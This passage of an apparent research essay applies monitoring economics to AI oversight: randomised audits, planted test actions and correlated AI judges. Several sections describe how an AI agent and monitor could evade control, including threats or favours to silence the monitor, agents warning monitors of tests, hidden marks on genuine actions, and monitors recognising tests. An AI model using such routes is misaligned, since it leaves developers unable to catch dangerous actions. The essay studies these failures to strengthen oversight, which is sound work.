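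The auditor can still work out how many accusations there were. Suppose the lotteries call for intervention in 50% of cases with an accusation, 5.2% of cases without one, and 7% of cases overall. An accusation raises the chance of intervention by 44.8 percentage points, so the share of cases with an accusation is (7 − 5.2)/44.8, or about 4%.

This resembles randomised response, a survey technique that adds random noise to people's answers to sensitive questions. Respondents usually add the noise themselves, so they could give the safe answer instead. A monitor under threat would do that, so the lottery has to be outside its control.

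### What the number of accusations reveals

When an auditor receives few accusations, the agents may be behaving well or the monitors may be afraid to report them. Suppose there are many pairs of agents and monitors, with payoffs the auditor doesn't know, and the monitors accuse 30% of the agents. It could be that every agent is innocent and 30% of the monitors are malicious, or that every agent is guilty and 70% of the monitors are too scared to report it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that, under a single pair of intervention rates, any level of accusations is compatible with any level of misconduct from 0% to 100%.

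The auditor can learn more by comparing two pairs of audit rates that have the same ratio. Suppose it doubles both rates for some of the monitor-agent pairs, from 20% and 4% to 40% and 8%. If an agent's conduct stays the same, this doubles everything the monitor compares, as well as the agent's losses from being accused and from silencing the monitor, so neither has a reason to change the report. But the gain from misconduct does not double, so misconduct can only become less attractive.

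Any pair whose report changed must then include an agent that stopped misbehaving. If accusations fall from 30% to 12%, misconduct has fallen by at least 18 percentage points, so at least 18% of agents misbehaved under the lower rates. The bound can be loose, because as many as 82% could still misbehave under the higher rates.

A rise in accusations is equally good evidence that misconduct has fallen. A guilty agent may have been using threats to silence a malicious monitor. Once the higher rates persuade the agent to behave, it may stop making threats, and the monitor then accuses it falsely.

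The main example shows what goes wrong if the auditor changes the ratio instead. At 20% and 4%, the agent misbehaves, the monitor accuses it every time, and the agent still comes out 3 ahead. Two different changes would make the accusations stop:

| Rates after an accusation and a clearance | Ratio | Accusations | Does the agent misbehave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 4% | 5 | always | yes |
| 50% and 10% | 5 | never | no |
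| 80% and 4% | 20 | never | yes |

In the last row, the auditor acts on more of the accusations, which makes it worthwhile for the agent to silence the monitor. The agent gives up 3.7 of its gain to do this and keeps 1.3. An auditor who looked only at the number of accusations would think both changes had worked.

Starting from a high ratio is no better. At rates of 20% and 1%, or 100% and 5%, the agent misbehaves and the monitor says nothing. The two policies have the same ratio, but comparing them is uninformative because neither produces accusations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend lowering the ratio until monitors start to accuse, then raising both rates together until the accusations decline.

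This method works only after both agents and monitors have had time to adapt. If only the monitors have adapted, raising both audit rates in proportion leaves every report unchanged. At that stage, it is more useful to raise one rate at a time. If the auditor raises only the rate after a clearance, and accusations rise from 2% to 9% before any agent reacts, then at least 7% of agents had been misbehaving without being reported, assuming no monitor is malicious. If the auditor raises only the rate after an accusation, any increase in accusations gives a minimum for the share of malicious monitors, provided interventions don't leak what the monitor reported.

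### Three ways that more cover can backfire

In the main example, intervening more often while lowering the ratio never increases misconduct. Chassang and Padró i Miquel list three ways this can fail when the payoffs are less convenient.

An intervention may harm innocent agents. Suppose it reduces an innocent agent's payoff by 4.5, as in one of the paper's variants, and a guilty agent's by 10, as before. If the auditor intervenes after 60% of accusations and 10% of clearances, an agent that misbehaves is accused and gets 5 − 6 = −1. Good behaviour gives it −0.45, so it behaves. If the auditor raises the rate after a clearance to 30%, misconduct still gives −1, but good behaviour now gives −1.35. The agent starts to misbehave because the extra interventions affect only agents the monitor clears. An AI agent would be in a similar position if training penalised it for every task that an audit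 interrupted.

The second failure involves malicious monitors, which can also use plausible deniability. In another variant, an intervention against an innocent agent lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the monitor's by 2. The innocent agent can also make threats, but it would need a threat of severity 2 to prevent a false accusation, and such a threat is worthwhile only when the ratio is above 21. A guilty agent stops silencing this monitor only when the ratio falls below about 8.7.

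Between those two ratios the reports are worse than useless. At 50% and 4%, for instance, the ratio is 12.5. Guilty agents silence the monitor, while innocent agents lose less by putting up with false accusations, so every accusation is false and every guilty agent is cleared. An auditor who lowered the ratio from 25 to 12.5 to encourage honest reports would gain only false ones, and would need to go below 8.7 before true accusations appeared.

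Finally, accusations can become rarer while misconduct becomes more common. In the paper's illustration, accusations fall from 70% to 30% and misconduct rises from 0% to 30%. These figures could result from again raising the intervention rate after a clearance from 10% to 30%, while the rate after an accusation stays at 60%. Suppose the extra interventions provoke 30% of agents into misconduct, as they did the agent described earlier, and their monitors now accuse them truthfully. The other 70% have nothing to gain from misconduct but have malicious monitors, which gain 2 from an intervention after a false accusation and 6 from one after a true clearance. At the old rates, these monitors make false accusations because accusing brings an expected 1.2 and clearing brings 0.6. The new rates raise the expected gain from clearing to 1.8, so they clear their agents instead.

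All three failures come from changing the ratio. The bound from raising both rates in proportion still holds when interventions harm the innocent and when some monitors are malicious, so it is safer to use when an auditor knows little about either condition.

### Incentives that the agent cannot see

If the agent pays the monitor to stay silent, the auditor can make it harder for them to agree on a price. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, suggest randomizing monitors' incentives and keeping those incentives secret from the agent.

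In their model, the agent gains from a crime and then offers the monitor a bribe to destroy the evidence. The auditor detects a false report with probability *q*, and a monitor who is caught loses its wage *w*. A false report therefore costs the monitor *qw* on average, so the monitor accepts any bribe larger than *qw*.

Suppose the crime is worth 5 to the agent, a report would cost it 10, and *q* is 10%. If every monitor earns the same wage, the agent knows exactly how large a bribe to offer. The auditor can then deter the crime only by paying a wage of 50, which raises the necessary bribe to 5, the agent's whole gain.

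Now suppose half of the monitors earn 50 and half earn nothing, and the agent cannot tell which kind it faces. A bribe of just over 5 would satisfy either kind but leave the agent no profit. A tiny bribe would satisfy only the unpaid monitors, so half the time the agent would be reported and lose 10, which cancels the gain. The agent doesn't profit from the crime with either bribe, and the average wage has fallen from 50 to 25.

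The best distribution spreads wages over the whole range. The share of monitors who earn *w* or less is

*F*(*w*) = 5/(10 − 0.1*w*) for *w* between 0 and 50

Half of the monitors still earn nothing, and the rest earn various amounts up to 50. The agent's expected profit is now zero whatever bribe it offers. The average wage is 50(1 − ln 2), or about 15, a saving of almost 70%.

These savings shrink or disappear if monitors already differ in ways the agent can't see. Ortner and Chassang model such a difference by adding a private reluctance to take bribes. Random wages help if most monitors have little reluctance and a few have a lot, but they hurt if most have a lot.

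Suppose monitors' reluctance ranges from 0 to 10, and the expected penalty for false reports (*qw*) is either fixed at 2 or equally likely to be 0 or 4. If the share of monitors with reluctance below *x* is √(*x*/10), most have little reluctance, and the random penalty deters agents whose gain is up to 7.4, compared with 7.2 for the fixed penalty. If the share is (*x*/10)², most have a lot of reluctance, and the random penalty deters agents only up to 9.1, compared with 9.2 for the fixed penalty. The choice between fixed and random penalties matters far less here than when all the monitors are alike.

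Ortner and Chassang also offer a test for auditors who don't know how reluctant their monitors are. The auditor should move towards whichever mix of incentives would produce more reports, given how agents behave at present. Suppose most monitors have medium incentives and report 2.5% of agents, while a few with strong incentives report 3% and a few with weak ones report 1%. Monitors split equally between strong and weak incentives would report only 2%, so moving towards that mix would increase crime. Comparing total reports before and after a change is misleading, because crime and bribes also change.

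The scheme also requires the monitor to know how strong its own incentives are and to be unable to prove this to the agent. A claim to have strong incentives would not be credible, because a monitor with weak ones would make the same claim to get a larger bribe. The auditor must also be able to commit to the mixture, since it would otherwise be tempted to pay every monitor nothing. A fixed total budget helps it commit.

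Unequal wages may also seem unfair. Ortner and Chassang note that the auditor could vary the scrutiny *q* instead, because only the product *qw* matters to the monitor. This version suits AI monitors better, since they have no wages. A developer could recheck some monitors' clearances far more often than others', or use secret tests to similar effect. The monitor would need to know that it was under close scrutiny without the agent knowing.

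### The auditor's own checks

Another way to avoid collusion is for the auditor to check the agent without a monitor. *Private Monitoring, Collusion and the Timing of Information* (Khalil, Lawarree and Scott, 2013) compares this with using a monitor. In the model, a worker may claim that an easy job is hard, to produce less and be paid for more effort than the job takes. A free but imperfect signal indicates whether the claim is true. Either the employer sees the signal privately, or a third party sees it and reports on it. As in Tirole's model, the third party can suppress evidence but cannot invent it.

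An employer who checks the work privately, and keeps any pay withheld after a bad signal, would be tempted to invent one. To be credible, the employer has to give the money away, for example to charity. If a third party does the checking, the worker would offer it a bribe of up to the full penalty to hide a bad signal, so the employer has to promise the third party a reward equal to the penalty. The employer loses the penalty money in both cases, and if the signal arrives after the work is done, the two arrangements are equally good.

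The signal also has to be fairly accurate to be worth using. Its errors penalise truthful workers, who would refuse the job unless the employer compensated them in advance. If half of all jobs really are hard, the signal must be right more than two-thirds of the time, and if 90% are hard, more than 91% of the time.

Private checks are better if the signal arrives before the work starts. After a bad signal, the employer can then make the job smaller and cut the pay. The smaller job loses the employer some output, which removes the temptation to invent a bad signal without wasting any money. Changing the size of the job does not help against bribery, because the third party doesn't care about the output. Khalil and colleagues conclude that early private checks beat a third party who is easy to bribe. A third party can be better if bribery is difficult, for example because a bribe is worth much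 less to the monitor than it costs the agent.

This suggests that an AI developer might do well to check an agent before giving it wide permissions, and to narrow the task if the result is bad. But in the model neither kind of signal uses any resources, whereas human checks are scarce, so the comparison covers only part of the developer's problem.

### Threats, payments and shared aims

The 5.2% rate in the main example owes most of its effect to the cost of the agent's own threats. An agent that silences the monitor at that rate loses about 0.5 on average from the interventions themselves and 4.5 from the retaliation it has to carry out. If retaliation were cheaper, the auditor would have to intervene after many more clearances:

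| Cost to the agent of one unit of retaliation | Highest ratio with honest reports | Necessary rate after a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 39% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

At zero cost the monitor contributes nothing, since deterring this agent takes a 50% audit rate with or without the monitor. An AI agent that could harm a monitor with little effort, for instance by corrupting its files, might be near the bottom of the table. But retaliation doesn't benefit the agent once the auditor has intervened. An agent that could not commit to retaliating would therefore have no credible threat, and the auditor could safely act only on accusations.

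Payments for silence weaken the remedy in a different way. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mostly leave them out because the agent has to pay each time a payment buys silence, whereas a successful threat costs little. They show that the agent won't reward silence if rewards are expensive enough compared with threats.

The optimal rates fail to deter the agent if it can reward the monitor's silence at a low enough loss to itself. Suppose the agent can promise the monitor a favour whenever the auditor does not intervene. With intervention rates of 50% after an accusation and 5.2% after a clearance, the favour must be worth about 4.35 to the monitor to keep it silent. If the agent loses as much by granting the favour as the monitor gains, its average loss from favours and occasional interventions is 4.6. The agent still gains 0.4 overall, so it misbehaves. Raising the rate after a clearance to about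 8% would deter it again. Random interventions therefore also help against such rewards, but the auditor needs more of them. Raising the monitor's gain from a true accusation would also work, as in Tirole's model.

A monitor that wants the agent to succeed can withhold a true accusation without being threatened or paid. The formula for the main example allows for this, because if an intervention against a guilty agent harms the monitor, there are rates at which it stays silent without any threat. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention communities that might not report corruption because donors would withdraw their aid.

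Suppose the monitor loses 4 whenever the auditor intervenes against a guilty agent, whatever the monitor reported. The monitor then clears the guilty agent whenever an accusation would make an intervention more likely, which is the case at any ratio above 1. The agent pays nothing for this silence, so the auditor again intervenes after 50% of clearances. Hidden incentives also become much less effective, because they work by making the agent unsure what price to offer. Here there is no price to negotiate, and the monitor has no reason to mislead the agent about how closely the auditor is watching.

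The auditor could not detect this arrangement by counting accusations. The monitor sends none at either 20% and 4% or 40% and 8%, and the auditor would also see none if every agent behaved perfectly.

The auditor has more options if the monitor also has some stake in telling the truth. Suppose that when the auditor intervenes against a guilty agent, the monitor loses 1 if it accused the agent and 3 if it cleared the agent, perhaps because the intervention exposes the false clearance. Without threats from the agent, the monitor now reports honestly as long as the intervention rate after accusations is at most three times the rate after clearances. If the auditor intervenes after 50% of accusations, it would have to intervene after about 17% of clearances. This is more than three times the rate in the main example, but only a third of the rate the auditor would need without the monitor.

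## Rewarding and testing the monitor

A monitor that nobody threatens or bribes can still fail by not reading the agent's actions. Suppose it loses 1 point for each action it reads and gains 50 for each dangerous action it catches. If 3% of the agent's actions are dangerous, reading one gains 1.5 points on average, which is more than the 1 point lost, so the monitor reads. If the agent improves and only 1% are dangerous, the average gain falls to 0.5, and the monitor does better by approving everything unread. The developer could raise the reward above 100, but the monitor would stop reading again if the agent improved enough. Once the monitor stops reading, the agent has a reason to misbehave again.

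### The solver-auditor game

Agarwal and colleagues build this loop into a game between two AI systems in training. They call the agent the solver and the monitor the auditor. In the simplest version, the monitor decides whether to send the agent's answer to a check that is always correct. The monitor gains *C* if the check catches a bad answer and loses *F* if the answer was good. Every check also subtracts *K* from the monitor's reward. The agent gains Ω from a bad answer and loses *D* if a check exposes it. Ω represents a tendency that ordinary training can create, such as giving a plausible wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty.

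The reasoning from the inspection game gives a mixed equilibrium:

- the agent misbehaves with probability (*F* + *K*)/(*C* + *F*)
- the monitor asks for a check with probability Ω/*D*

With *C* = 199, *F* = *K* = 1, Ω = 1 and *D* = 10, the agent misbehaves 1% of the time and the monitor checks 10% of answers. A heavier penalty for the agent again reduces only how often the monitor checks.

Unlike in the inspection game, the developer chooses the monitor's payoffs as well as the agent's. In theory, the developer can therefore set the equilibrium anywhere. For example, raising *C* to 1,999 would cut misbehaviour to 0.1%.

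### Why the rewards change during training

In practice, the two systems may never settle at that equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that nothing in general draws them towards it, so the rates of checking and misbehaviour could keep rising and falling in turn.

The developer would most like the agent to behave and the monitor to rarely ask for a check, but that isn't an equilibrium as long as the agent gains anything by misbehaving. The developer could make constant checking stable by rewarding the monitor for every check it requests, useful or not. Every answer would then need a check, though, and the monitor was supposed to make that unnecessary.

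Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller change the rewards during training. Each training step changes the two systems only slightly, so new rewards can take effect before the monitor has stopped checking. The controller chooses among eight sets of rewards. One raises the monitor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7, and another raises the agent's reward for declining to answer from 0.1 to 0.55.

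After each round, the controller scores the pair on problems kept out of training. A correct answer that the monitor leaves alone counts 1, a wrong answer that it catches 0.5, a declined problem 0.1, a correct answer that it flags −0.3, and a wrong answer that it misses −1. The controller keeps an average score for each set of rewards, giving recent rounds more weight. It chooses the set for the next round by Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to each average, with more noise for sets it has not tried lately, and picks the set with the highest total.

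### The coding experiment

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, as both agent and monitor. For each problem, the agent either wrote a Python program or declined. The monitor read the program and either wrote one test that a faulty program should fail or declined. Separate tests supplied with the problems determined whether the program was correct.

Training ran for 80 rounds (the paper's "outer iterations"). In each round, the agent trained first and then the monitor. Agarwal and colleagues measured hallucination, meaning wrong programs as a share of all attempts, including those where the agent declined. On 200 held-out problems with eight attempts each, the rates were:

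| Training method | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Changing rewards | 0.286 |
| Fixed default rewards | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Agent trained alone | 0.622 |

On 400 recent programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the agent trained with changing rewards hallucinated at a rate of 0.5675, compared with 0.84 for the one trained with rewards of 0 or 1. But it declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall. It also did worse than the untrained model by the developer's own scoring.

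The improvement seems to have come mostly from the agent declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained agent to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 85% of them, about the same as the untrained model's hallucination rate. It failed 99% of the problems it would otherwise have declined. So the agent had learned to recognise many problems it would get wrong, which is useful to someone who has to rely on its answers, but it had not become much better at solving them.

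After 46 rounds, the monitor in the run with fixed default rewards declined to test 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues say that testing stopped being worthwhile as correct programs became common, which is the problem described at the start of this section. This can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of attempts on held-out problems were still wrong when training ended.

The rewards may be another cause. The monitor gained 1 for a catch, but lost 1 when its test failed a correct program and 0.15 when its test missed a bug. If it declined to write a test, it gained 0.05 when the program was correct and lost nothing when it was wrong. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, and the monitor's tests expose 20% of the wrong ones and fail 20% of the correct ones. Writing a test then loses 0.032 on average, while declining gains 0.02. A monitor with tests this inaccurate would therefore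 learn to decline even though most programs are wrong.

With the monitor silent, the agent no longer had a reason to be cautious, because under the default rewards a wrong program that the monitor missed earned the agent 0.1, the same as declining.

Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, from a single random seed, so the comparison might come out differently in a second run. The version with rewards of 0 or 1 is also a weak baseline, because its agent had no reason to decline. The agent gained nothing by declining and lost nothing when the monitor caught it.

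It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. It used each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value differed by less than 0.02. Perhaps the variety of rewards helped and the choice among them hardly mattered. A run that switched rewards at random would help settle this. In another test, also with one seed, changing the rewards half as often and training longer in between gave a better result than the main schedule, and changing them twice as often gave a worse one.

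### What a human auditor lacks

The tests that came with the problems showed whether the monitor was right about every program, including those it had cleared, so each miss could be used in training immediately. A human auditor with 50 audits for 1,000 actions can check only 5% of them, and if the auditor audits the actions the monitor accuses, the monitor chooses which ones are checked.

For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending a judge every accusation and a random share of the clearances. The random choice comes after the monitor has reported, and neither AI system can see it. A monitor that clears everything without reading it therefore risks being caught.

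That risk is small when dangerous actions are rare. If 1% of actions are dangerous and the judge reviews 4% of clearances, clearing an action without reading it leads to an exposed miss only 0.04% of the time. If reading lowers the monitor's payoff by 1, the penalty for an exposed miss must be at least 2,500 to make reading worthwhile.

The review also gives the developer a very noisy estimate of how many dangerous actions the monitor wrongly clears. If the monitor wrongly clears five a day, a 4% review finds none of them on about 82% of days. When the review does find one, the developer has to count it as 25, because only one in 25 clearances is reviewed.

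### Questions with known answers

An auditor can test a monitor without waiting for the agent to do something dangerous. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract in which the monitor's pay depends on cases whose answer the principal already knows. The economists Alchian and Demsetz, who posed the title's question, answered it by making the monitor the owner of the firm. Rahman objects that an owner who pays the workers himself has a reason to understate their work.

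Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title begins with Ann, a restaurant owner, who hires Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night without counting, and a bonus for reporting no mismatch fails in the same way. Checking whether Bob reports mismatches about as often as Ann expects would not help either, because a monitor can rest and make up reports at the expected rate, as Rahman explains for a similar case in the 2009 version.

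To solve this, Ann secretly takes some money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage until he has counted the money.

When there is also an agent to watch, the owner occasionally tells the agent in secret to shirk, and pays the monitor only if its report matches the instruction. When the agent is told to work, its own pay depends on the monitor's reports, so it has a reason to do as it is told.

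Many organisations already use tests of this kind. Rahman mentions police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in, and online task markets that mix in images whose quality the employer already knows. At airports, a system called threat image projection adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage.

Airport screeners need false weapons added to their images for reasons beyond incentives. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets, and answer "nothing there" faster, when targets appear in 2% of images than when they appear in 50%. False weapons make targets more common and give screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide.

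### When looking pays

Suppose the auditor turns a share *t* of the day's 1,000 actions into tests, by secretly telling the agent to do something that looks dangerous but is harmless. The monitor earns *A* for accusing a test and *B* for clearing an ordinary action, and nothing for a report that doesn't match. Reading an action costs it 1 and always reveals what the agent did. For now, assume that the agent misbehaves only when told to. The monitor's average payoff per action is then:

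| What the monitor does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Reads and reports honestly | *tA* + (1 − *t*)*B* − 1 |
| Clears without reading | (1 − *t*)*B* |
| Accuses without reading | *tA* |

The monitor does at least as well by reading as by clearing without reading if *tA* is at least 1, and at least as well as by accusing without reading if (1 − *t*)*B* is at least 1. The smallest rewards that work are therefore *A* = 1/*t* and *B* = 1/(1 − *t*), as in Rahman's contract. The monitor is indifferent at exactly these rewards, so the developer should offer slightly more.

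| Tests per 1,000 actions | Reward for accusing a test | Reward for clearing an ordinary action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.001 |

With ten tests a day, a reward of 100 is enough, whereas the random review needs a penalty of 2,500. The tests use up no audits, because the auditor already knows the answers. The monitor also no longer loses its incentive to read when the agent improves.

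If the monitor's reading is unreliable, the rewards must be larger. Suppose the monitor recognises 80% of the tests it reads and sees danger in 5% of ordinary actions. Both rewards then rise by a factor of 1/(0.8 − 0.05), or about 1.33, so the reward for accusing a test becomes 133.

The auditor can make tests arbitrarily rare only if there is no limit on the rewards. If no reward can exceed 50, at least 2% of actions must be tests. Rahman also shows that the auditor can't eliminate tests in this setting, because a monitor that knows the agent will always behave has no reason to look.

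TrueBit, a system for checking computations on a blockchain, has the same limit. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the system forces a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever reports it. The jackpot must be about a thousand times the cost of checking one task, so the largest jackpot the system can pay limits how large a task can be. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the forced errors and having several solvers work on each task, so that nobody can earn anything without working.

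### Real danger among the tests

Rahman's contract pays the monitor nothing for accusing an agent that was told to behave, since in equilibrium such an agent does behave. But an AI agent may have aims of its own and misbehave anyway, and the auditor most needs accusations in those cases. To reward them, the auditor would have to audit every accusation that doesn't correspond to a test and pay *A* if the audit confirms it. With ten tests and ten real dangers a day, this takes ten audits a day if the monitor is honest and makes no mistakes.

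With that change, tests also discourage a monitor from withholding true accusations. Suppose the monitor reads every action, can't tell tests from real dangers, and gains *G* whenever a real danger gets past the auditor. If half of the dangerous actions it sees are real, clearing one gives up a reward of 100 for an even chance of gaining *G*, which is worthwhile only if *G* exceeds about 200 (ignoring the reward of about 1 for a clearance). If there is one real danger for every ten tests, *G* must exceed about 1,100. The protection therefore grows as real danger becomes rarer, whereas it would shrink if the monitor earned rewards only for real catches.

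A side contract between the agent and the monitor could still be worth more than that for one very important action. The calculation also fails completely if the monitor knows which dangerous actions are tests.

### When the agent warns the monitor

An agent that is secretly instructed to misbehave as a test can tell the monitor about the instruction. If it always does so, the monitor accuses the agent in the ten tests and clears the other 990 actions without reading them. The monitor then earns every reward and has a perfect record, but it lets through any action that is actually dangerous.

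Occasional warnings are enough to do damage. Let *w* be the share of tests that the monitor knows about in advance. It accuses those without reading. Among the remaining actions, the chance of meeting a test is lower, so reading them is worthwhile only if *A* is at least (1 − *tw*)/[*t*(1 − *w*)]. With ten tests per 1,000 actions, this gives:

| Share of tests the monitor knows about | Reward needed for accusing a test |
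|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 50% | 199 |
| 90% | 991 |
| 100% | no reward is enough |

Rahman acknowledges that the contract is weak against collusion, but replies that a warning to the monitor is only cheap talk, so there is still an equilibrium in which the monitor ignores it. This reply is not very reassuring when both sides would gain from an equilibrium in which the monitor acts on it.

He also describes a version that pays the agent when the monitor misses a test. The agent then has a reason to give false warnings, so the monitor can't rely on them, although it could still pay the agent for true ones. This remedy looks dangerous for AI systems, because rewarding an agent when its planted misbehaviour goes unnoticed would train it to hide misbehaviour.

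It may be safer to leave the agent out of the test, as Ann does when she takes the money herself. An auditor could insert a fabricated dangerous action into the record that the monitor reads. The agent would not know about it, so it could not warn the monitor. But if the agent and the monitor had agreed on a hidden mark for the agent's genuine actions, the monitor could recognise the inserted one by its missing mark.

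### When tests look like tests

The monitor may also recognise tests without any help. The table above applies to this case: a monitor that can spot 90% of tests at a glance needs nearly ten times the reward before it will read the rest.

Rahman notes that telling a worker to shirk wastes some work, and suggests that the principal could instead ask for something that wastes none, such as a change of socks. This works in his model because the monitor observes either everything about the worker or nothing. A real monitor could learn to look only at the socks. Any harmless test that wastes little work is likely to differ from real danger in a similar way, and the monitor needs to find only one difference to tell the two apart.

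Airport security has a similar problem. The false weapons are prerecorded pictures, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* examines whether they resemble real weapons. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether planted targets help people find targets that look different from the planted ones. An auditor should ask whether planted dangers help an AI monitor find different kinds of danger, because a developer can plant only the kinds it has thought of.

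AI systems may be better than people at noticing tests. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a capable agent may detect that it is being evaluated or monitored and change its behaviour. It recommends sending observations to human overseers through a one-way channel, so that nothing goes back to the agent. Earlier research found that AI systems that judge other systems' work favour longer answers or answers in a certain position. *Context Over Content* (2026) asks whether the description of the evaluation can also change a verdict, without leaving any sign in the judge's written reasoning. If it can, reading a monitor's reasoning would not reveal whether it treats tests differently.

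Feedback makes this harder. Airport screeners learn immediately when a weapon they spotted was a planted image, which helps them improve. A monitor with its own aims would learn from the same feedback what tests look like. Withholding test results from the monitor avoids this in deployment, but during training the reward is itself feedback. If *A* is 100 for a test and the developer rarely confirms a real danger, training mostly rewards the monitor for finding tests.

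Rahman also proves a more general result, which might seem to remove the worry that each monitor needs another to watch it, without end. The principal need only deter shortcuts that could change the monitor's reports in some situation. A shortcut that never changes the reports, whatever the agent does, is harmless because the monitor still exposes the agent.

That standard is much stricter than passing every test so far. The proof assumes that the principal can ask the agent for any action in the model, so any shortcut that affects the reports can be detected. A monitor that reads file deletions carefully but never looks at network traffic would pass any number of tests made of file deletions. An auditor could make tests more realistic by building them from dangerous actions confirmed in earlier audits, but these would cover only the kinds of danger already caught.

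## Reports from several monitors

Two monitors can agree because they make the same mistakes, or because each does better by matching the other's report. A developer who adds a second monitor because they distrust the first may therefore not get stronger evidence of danger when the two agree.

### Two independent monitors and two copies

Suppose 1% of actions are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it flags 9 dangerous and 49.5 harmless ones on average, so a flagged action has about a 15% chance of being dangerous.

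A second monitor with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first's, also flags 8.1 of those 9 dangerous actions but only about 2.5 of the 49.5 harmless ones. An action that both flag therefore has a 77% probability of being dangerous. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the odds rise from 1:99 to 18:99 after the first flag and 324:99 after the second. A third would raise the probability to 98%.

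If the second monitor is a copy that always agrees with the first, both flag the same 9 dangerous actions and the same 49.5 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged action is dangerous therefore stays at 15%, and adding more copies doesn't change it.

Most pairs of monitors fall in between. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, both flag a harmless action with probability 0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95, and a dangerous action with probability 0.9² + ρ × 0.9 × 0.1.

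| Correlation of errors | Dangerous actions both accuse | Harmless actions both accuse | Chance that an action both accuse is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 0.21 | 8.3 | 12.4 | 40% |
| 0.56 | 8.6 | 28.8 | 23% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 15% |

Correlation matters most to an auditor who stops the actions both monitors accused without checking them. At a correlation of 0.56, that auditor would stop about 29 harmless actions a day instead of 2 or 3. Correlation matters much less to an auditor who checks before acting. With 50 audits, this auditor checks the actions both monitors accused first, then those only one accused. In each of the first three rows, the auditor finds about 8.8 dangerous actions a day, because the actions both accused fit within the budget. With two copies of the same monitor they don't fit, and the auditor finds 7.7, the same as with one monitor.

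### How independent language models are

The two middle correlations in the table come from language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their errors. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The paper converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

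effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which is about 3.5 for the ten judges. This figure describes how much the judges' average varies by chance, so it doesn't mean that 3.5 judges could replace the ten.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong at once 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Adjusting for how difficult the questions were for the small models barely changed the correlation among the leading models on the same dataset.

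Earlier work is consistent with this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best single member. The papers disagree on whether buying from several companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models.

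Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap in their errors. A leading model and a small open one had an error correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the added independence didn't make up for the small models' much weaker judgement, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

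An average correlation can also hide a small group that always fails together. Suppose three of ten monitors are copies and the rest are independent. The average correlation is only 0.07 and the effective number is above 6, yet the three copies could by themselves satisfy a rule that requires three accusations. Hossain and colleagues recommend looking for such patterns on a small set of examples with trusted answers. That works for honest mistakes, but monitors with a shared aim could behave well on those examples if they recognised them.

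### When one accusation is not enough

Requiring several accusations before intervening also changes how the agent and the monitors behave. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model a person who has two opportunities to commit an offence, each in view of a different witness. A judge sees only whether each witness accuses the person and can't verify the accusations. In AI terms, the person is the agent, the witnesses are monitors and the judge is the auditor.

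A monitor in this model wants a guilty agent stopped. It also has a private bias for or against the agent, and it suffers retaliation or stigma if it accuses the agent and the auditor does not intervene. The auditor intervenes when the probability that the agent has committed at least one offence reaches a fixed threshold, such as 90%.

If the penalty is severe, the auditor in equilibrium intervenes only after two accusations, and not always even then. If the auditor sometimes intervened after one, it would always intervene after two, because a second accusation makes guilt more likely. The agent would then never offend, so the auditor would know that every accusation was false and would never intervene, a contradiction.

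This rule gives the agent a reason to stop at one offence. Suppose each monitor accuses 60% of the time after seeing an offence and 20% of the time otherwise, and two accusations always lead to intervention. The chance of intervention is 4% with no offence, 12% with one and 36% with two. The second offence adds three times as much risk as the first, so an agent that finds the first barely worthwhile won't commit the second.

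The monitors' information is then negatively correlated, and a monitor that has seen an offence expects less support for an accusation than one that has seen nothing. A monitor that has seen an offence knows that the other has seen none, so it expects the other to accuse only 20% of the time. If the agent offends half the time, a monitor that has seen nothing thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other has seen an offence, and expects it to accuse 33% of the time.

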